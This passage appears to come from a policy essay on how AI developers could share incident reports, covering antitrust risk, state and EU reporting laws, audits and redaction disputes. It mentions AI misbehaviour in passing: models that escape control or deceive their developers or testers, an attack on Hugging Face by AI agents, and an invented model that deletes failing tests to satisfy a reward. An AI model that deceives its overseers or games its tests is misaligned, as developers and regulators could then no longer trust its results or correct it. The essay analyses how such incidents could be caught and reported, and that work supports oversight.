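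Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also objected to letting a few large companies write the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver and said that OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. A panel of antitrust experts considered the question in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most rejected an exemption but wanted guidance or review letters.

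Guidance would probably be enough for an exchange like INPO's, because most of the legal risk comes from agreements about pace. It would not remove the risk altogether, because private plaintiffs can sue whatever the agencies think, and American law triples their damages. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the subscribers' lawsuit over the alleged slowdown names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, partners in a joint research project who notify the government can limit their damages to the actual loss. If a company put the chance of losing a $100 million claim at 1 per cent, this limit would cut its expected damages from $3 million to $1 million. Holland & Knight considers such protection only partial.

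### Duties to report

Governments can also require developers to report incidents. The main rules so far are:

| | In force | Who receives incident reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The state, which is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
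| European Union's AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the accompanying code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. OpenAI's blueprint says that SB 315 shares requirements with the California and New York laws, and proposes that Congress base a federal law on all three.

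None of these incident reports has to be shared with rival developers. California exempts them from public-records requests, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary with the details removed. Because there are so few developers, the summary will have to be vague to hide their identities. As the NRC's handling of Davis-Besse showed, a government that collects incident reports must also employ people to work out which ones matter to other companies and warn them.

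A duty to report also changes a firm's incentives less than it might seem. Suppose the state keeps a report secret and passes nothing on. The firm then receives no lessons, its rivals become no safer and its customers learn nothing, so R, p × D and c all drop out. The firm compares its legal exposure, still $0.5 million, with the expected penalty for silence. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so on these figures a firm that cares only about money reports if it thinks the chance of paying the full penalty is above one half. A penalty on that scale wouldn't persuade such a firm to reveal a production method worth $50 million to it, though the law doesn't ask developers to reveal production methods.

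Requiring every developer to report incidents publicly would reduce c in a different way. A company looks worse than its silent rivals if it alone admits an incident. If all had to report, customers could no longer mistake a rival's silence for safety. The requirement would not help a company whose record really is worse, and it would penalise the developer that looks hardest for problems, since that developer would find more to report.

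What developers must report depends on how an incident is defined. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from a model that escapes control or from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would most plausibly have to qualify as deception, and lawyers could argue about whether it did. OpenAI's blueprint, published a month before the attack, would require reports of critical incidents "involving deployed models", but nearly all of the attacking agents ran a model that OpenAI had not released. Khan compares this uncertainty to that surrounding a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years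 later.

Audits could check whether developers report honestly. California does not require an outside audit, but the European code of practice calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases, and OpenAI wants Congress to require a yearly audit of large developers. Khan objects that OpenAI's proposed audit would test whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether its public reports are complete or its redactions justified. She suggests filing an unredacted version with a regulator and having someone rule on disputed redactions. She also thinks that, with only about five companies to assess, a government team might be quicker and more independent than an industry of private auditors. Such a team could also pass on warnings, because it would see every developer's reports. But developers would be disclosing secrets to a body that might later prosecute them. The airlines'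 programmes overcame that fear by waiving most penalties, but OpenAI's own blueprint opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harm.

### An exchange confined to incidents and hazards

Developers can keep m low by agreeing in advance on what they will not discuss. An exchange could cover what a model did, which control failed, how staff noticed and what stopped it from happening again. It would exclude model architecture, training data and training methods. It would also exclude release dates and test results for unreleased models, the subjects that most worry antitrust lawyers.

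The objection is that the most useful lessons are technical, and that an outsider may need trade secrets to judge a model's risks. METR and Apollo have asked to study training runs at OpenAI for this reason. If something in a model's training taught it to deceive its testers, a developer in an exchange that excludes training could report the deception but not its cause. Other developers would learn that their own models might do the same, but not how to prevent it.

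In the worked example, a developer can share detail only if it loses no more than 1.5 to copying, or 3 per cent of a method worth 50. With anonymity and full legal protection, the limit rises to about 2.4, or 5 per cent. Even if all the other arrangements worked, the developer would keep nearly all of the method to itself.

A small part of a method may be enough, however. In the invented case of the model that deletes failing tests, the developer could give the same lesson to different readers in different depth:

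- Rivals learn that a reward for having no failures can teach a model to delete the tests, and that they should check whether the number of tests has changed.
- An embedded evaluator sees the training environment and confirms that the explanation is right.
- Nobody outside the company receives the environment itself.

A rival that reads the warning can search its own training environments for the same mistake without learning anything about how the other company builds good ones. Many of the failures of 2026 began with badly configured networks or tests, so warnings about them would need to disclose even less.

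This reply is weaker for safeguards that also improve the product. If the remedy for a dangerous fault is a better way of training models to follow instructions, a summary that omits the training method also omits the remedy. Developers would then describe the fault but withhold the remedy, at least until rivals worked it out for themselves. Other companies matched OpenAI's reasoning method in only a few months, but a model with an uncorrected fault can do a lot of damage in that time.

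A limit on scope also gives developers an excuse to hide embarrassing failures. A company can say that explaining a failure would reveal how it trains its models, and rivals cannot check whether that is true. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposed exceptions for security, trade secrets and proprietary information are broad enough to cover almost anything. Someone who has seen the full record therefore has to decide what may stay out of a report. Embedded evaluators could do this if developers let them report to the exchange as well as to the public. At OpenAI, however, if Transluce disagrees with a redaction, it can appeal only to company executives and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.
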